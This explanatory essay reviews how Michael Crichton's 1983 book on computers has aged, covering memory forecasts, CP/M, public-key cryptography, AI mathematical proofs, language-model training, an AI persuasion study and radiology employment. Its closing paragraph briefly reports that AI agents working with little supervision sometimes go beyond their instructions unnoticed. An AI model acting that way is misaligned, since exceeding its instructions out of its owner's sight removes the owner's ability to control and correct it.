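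Crichton's essay can survive this objection if we read it as being about how people see themselves. People carry heavy packs up mountains for pleasure and don't mind that a donkey could do it. Similarly, someone might go on writing, diagnosing or casting the I Ching without needing to do it better than a machine. I think this is the more durable part of his essay, and his closing question about other things to do suggests it. But this reading gives up the claim that people will "remain supreme", and it is little help to a radiologist who has to earn a living.

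## How well have its judgments held up?

In roughly 2001, Crichton looked back at *Electronic Life* and said he was "pretty impressed by what I got right". He thought the book had anticipated the Internet and the use of computers to communicate and to find people with the same special interests. He said the biggest thing he missed was the fax, because he had not expected people to send documents with a separate machine.

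The Slashdot reviewer, who otherwise disliked the book, confirms that Crichton expected networks to become more important. He saw them as a convenience because computers could send each other pictures, which nobody could do in a telephone call, and one person could leave information for another to pick up later. Email and photo sharing caught on for much the same reasons. Crichton was a little generous to himself in recalling that only a government and academic network existed in 1983, since owners of home computers could already pay to dial in to services such as CompuServe. He was probably too hard on himself about the fax, since by 2001, as he noticed, more and more documents were going straight from one computer to another.

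### Memory, calculators and CP/M

Crichton predicted that machines with 512K to 1000K of RAM would be commonplace by the mid-1990s. Apple began selling a 512K Macintosh in September 1984, about a year after the book came out. Crichton bought one to play with at home and, according to *Spotlight on Michael Crichton's Technological Developments*, had replaced his office IBM with a Mac two days later. In 1995, Windows 95 needed at least 4,000K, and many new machines had twice that.

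The figures in his entry could have supported either a good forecast or the one he made. If memory in ordinary machines went from 4K in 1977 to 16K in 1983, it grew fourfold in six years. At that rate, 64K would become 1,024K in twelve more years, which is about the top of his range. But if the 1983 figure should be the 64K that many users already wanted, memory had grown sixteenfold, and the same calculation gives about 16,000K. He was right that users would keep wanting more memory.

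This was a cautious forecast from someone who had predicted the pocket calculator in 1967. Within the decade he had allowed, shops were selling pocket calculators with a square-root key for much less than a hundred dollars. He deserved better than a D, although the only account of the exam is his own, written after he knew the outcome. He was slightly wrong about Texas Instruments. Other companies, including Busicom of Japan, sold pocket models first, and Texas Instruments did not sell one under its own name until 1972. But its engineers had a working hand-held prototype in a Dallas laboratory by 1967, so the device the instructor mocked already existed.

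His advice about CP/M was poor. CP/M was an operating system, the basic program that runs all the others, and it was common on small business computers around 1980. The Slashdot reviewer reports that Crichton recommended a CP/M machine because so many excellent programs ran on it. Choosing a computer for its programs was sensible, but he considered only existing programs, and publishers were moving to the IBM PC and Microsoft's DOS. Lotus 1-2-3, the spreadsheet that persuaded many offices to buy a PC, came out in January 1983 and did not run on CP/M. When Staples listed Crichton's seven machines in February 1985, two were IBMs and none was a CP/M machine.

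### The complaints of 2002

On page 69, Crichton calls arcade games "the hula hoops of the '80s", but he then says that computer games, unlike hula hoops, are a step towards "a permanent alteration of our world", and he expects "ever more elaborate and challenging games". The Slashdot reviewer took the hula hoop phrase as a dismissal of computer games and said Crichton had missed their future. This was part of the reviewer's case that the book was "not worth buying at a garage sale" for anyone but a Crichton completist. The reviewer does seem right that Crichton didn't foresee that games would sell expensive home computers.

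He also had reason to think the arcade craze was fading. A reader responding to the review said that arcades at the time were moving video games to the back and pinball machines to the front. American sales of home game consoles collapsed soon after the book appeared and recovered only when Nintendo arrived.

The reviewer also wrote that Crichton expected computers to become as normal as washing machines but never anticipated that they would be everywhere. Yet in his 1983 interview with Micro Discovery, Crichton said they would be "very inexpensive and ubiquitous". The interview was publicity for the book, so the reviewer may have described the book accurately even if Crichton did expect computers to be everywhere. Crichton was also talking about machines that people knowingly use, and neither remark shows that he foresaw the hidden computers in cars and door locks.

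The complaint about thin research is stronger. The entry on computer crime takes up three pages, and the reviewer found only four hard facts in it and no actual crimes, although newspapers were reporting them and books on the subject had existed for a decade. One fact was that institutions lost between $5 billion and $30 billion a year, a range so wide that it mostly shows nobody knew the real figure. Two others conflict, as the reviewer reports them. Citibank is said to handle $30 billion a day in customers' transactions, and all American banks together $400 billion a year, but at that rate Citibank alone would pass $400 billion on the fourteenth day. The $400 billion was probably a daily figure, and either Crichton or the reviewer could have made the mistake.

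The fourth fact was that someone had broken the "Stanford public key code" in 1982. Crichton apparently did not describe the code, but he probably meant a system that Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman of Stanford published in 1978 and that the cryptographer Adi Shamir broke in 1982. In a public-key system, anyone can use a published key to scramble a message, but only the owner of the matching private key can read it.

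In a small version of Merkle and Hellman's system, the owner starts with a private list in which each number is larger than the sum of those before it, such as 2, 3, 7, 14. The owner multiplies each number by 7 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 30, which gives the public list 14, 21, 19, 8. To send the digits 1, 0, 1, 1, a sender adds the first, third and fourth public numbers and transmits the total, 41. An eavesdropper has to find which public numbers add up to 41. Trial and error is easy with four numbers but hopeless with a hundred. The owner multiplies 41 by 13, which undoes the multiplication by 7, and again keeps the remainder after dividing by 30, which is 23. The only way to make 23 from the private list is 2 + 7 + 14, so the digits are 1, 0, 1, 1.

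Shamir found a practical way to turn the public list back into an easy one without knowing the owner's secret numbers. RSA, a rival public-key system from MIT, survived, and public-key codes now protect almost every purchase on the web, though a reader of Crichton's entry might have concluded that such codes had failed.

### Are computers still stupid?

Kirkus Reviews reports that Crichton called computers stupid but allowed that they might get super-smart. On 2 December 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a five-page solution to the invariant subspace problem, signed by its language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text), Claude.

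The problem concerns linear operators, rules that move the points of a space without bending straight lines or shifting the origin. A rule that doubles horizontal distances and leaves vertical ones alone sends the horizontal axis to itself, so that axis is an invariant subspace. In a complex space with a finite number of dimensions (at least two), every linear operator has an invariant subspace other than the trivial ones, the origin and the whole space. Mathematicians wanted to know whether the same is true in a Hilbert space, which has lengths and angles but can have infinitely many dimensions. They required the operator to be bounded, meaning there is a limit to how much it stretches anything, and the subspace to be closed, meaning it contains its own limit points.

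Specialists had tried for decades to determine whether every bounded operator on a Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than the trivial ones. According to *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?*, on the Spanish blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026), Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced in 2013 that the answer was yes, then withdrew their paper after a gap turned up within days. Per Enflo, who had found counterexamples in a wider class of spaces in the 1980s, also argued for yes in 2023. Claude's paper shows that the answer is no by constructing an operator with no such subspace. The operator is the limit of a sequence of operators on larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces, each built from an operator that sends everything to zero when applied enough times.

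The model had some help from OpenAI's recent work on an easier, related question. It took in a construction from that work on 5 November and had the proof nine days later. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and worked on the wording. Anthropic also released a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check that every step follows from earlier ones. For *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), the site Go Check Yourself rebuilt the proof and ran it through three separate checking programs, which all accepted it. These programs don't check whether a theorem is the one mathematicians had in mind, so the auditors also confirmed that the definitions match the Hilbert-space problem.

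*Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an AI model also settled the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem from 1939, on a Sunday in July, and that mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning.

It is hard to call a machine stupid when it can do this. Crichton's idea of a computer came from languages like BASIC, in which a person writes every instruction. Nobody writes a language model's behaviour that way. It depends on billions or even trillions of numbers called parameters, and Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) explains that researchers have no idea how to choose good values in advance. They start with random values and have the model predict the next word of a text. After each attempt, a separate algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct word slightly more likely,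 and this process repeats trillions of times.

The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct word. A probability of 10 percent gives an error of about 2.3, and 20 percent gives about 1.6. For each parameter, the algorithm calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, then adjusts the parameter slightly to lower it. Nobody writes rules about grammar or Hilbert spaces. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic wrote that its models learn their own strategies, which are "inscrutable to us".

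Crichton's description is still correct in a narrow sense, because people write the program that carries out the training and the chips follow each instruction literally. But readers can no longer learn much from it about what the machine can do. Training also removes the obstacle that unstated skills posed for expert systems.

### The human touch

Crichton's claim that people would remain supreme covered surgery and also, in Kirkus's summary, "non-rational modes of contact". Persuading a stranger seems a fair test of the latter. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people chatted by text with AI systems or human persuaders. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for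 prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 percentage points more than a chat about something neutral did, and the AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters.

In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers, from a firm that had collected for the charity for seven years, raised 6.6 pence more per person than a neutral chat, and the AI raised 21.3 pence more. People also rated the AI more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the fundraisers.

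The AI systems seem to have won mainly by supplying more information. Their replies averaged 294 words and came almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held an AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. This might look like a partial defence of the human touch, but persuaders who relied on stories, values or sympathetic listening did no better than those who relied on facts. (Inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.)

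Five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. The experiments also involved only text between strangers. A fundraiser on the doorstep might do better against a machine, and an old friend would probably do better too.

### Radiologists still have jobs

In Crichton's 1984 essay, an X-ray machine puts a radiologist out of work. AI can now do at least some of that machine's work. Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, describes CheXNet, a free AI model from 2017 that was trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays and detects pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, says newer systems can measure tumours, pick out urgent scans and in some cases draft an interpretation.

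The job losses have not followed. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because machines would do better within five or ten years. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States has since grown by about 10 percent, and that their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites an official projection that radiology jobs will grow 5 percent from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3 percent for all occupations. Hinton has since said he was speaking only about analysing images.

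One reason is that radiologists also advise other doctors, and some carry out procedures. Another is that Medicare and Medicaid, the American public insurance programmes, pay for a reading only if a licensed physician makes the final interpretation. AI can also create work. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Curtis Langlotz of Stanford points out that somebody has to track down everything the software detects and decide which findings are false.

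Cheaper and faster scans also lead to more scans. Caseloads rose by 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025. One company's software, which drafts the conclusions of reports, is meant to save a radiologist close to an hour per shift. If a shift lasts eight hours, each case then takes about 7/8 as long, and with 25 percent more cases, people would still have about 9 percent more work (7/8 × 1.25 ≈ 1.09). This is only a rough illustration, but it weakens the objection that human work must shrink each time machines improve, because the amount of work can grow even as the range of tasks left for people narrows.

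That may not last. Christoph Herpfer, an economist interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez, expects the job to survive until AI can do all of its tasks, and Congress could change the payment rule. For now, much of the work needs a person in the room. O'Donnell and Jones (2026) report in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* that the San Francisco Bay Area is short of 600 imaging technicians, who position patients and operate the scanners. Tonie Reincke, a radiologist who performs procedures, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a computer "can't hold a patient's hand when they're crying". Crichton's example of the surgeon has therefore held up better than his general claim, though perhaps only because robots have developed more slowly than language models.

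### Programming and the off switch

Crichton's doubts about teaching every child to program look sound. By 2002, a Slashdot reader was asking when manufacturers had stopped including BASIC with their computers, and most people now use a computer every day without ever having written a program. Paying for lessons was reasonable, since programming was a well-paid trade for decades, but children who missed out were not doomed. AI has since weakened the case for compulsory programming because it can write the code. For example, Anthropic credits Claude with a 3,753-line Lean proof of the invariant subspace result.

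People still have reason to learn some tasks that machines can do. Wu warns that a radiologist can't safely hand over a task without understanding it well enough to notice when the machine is wrong. The same is true of someone who asks an AI to write a program. This supports the broader kind of computer literacy that Harold Howe wanted in 1983 more than drilling children in BASIC.

The reassurance The Christian Science Monitor quoted, "It's only a machine", has aged less well. It suited an Apple II, which did nothing until its owner typed a command or ran a program. AI agents use language models to carry out long tasks with little supervision. They sometimes go beyond their instructions, and an owner who doesn't notice has no reason to turn them off.
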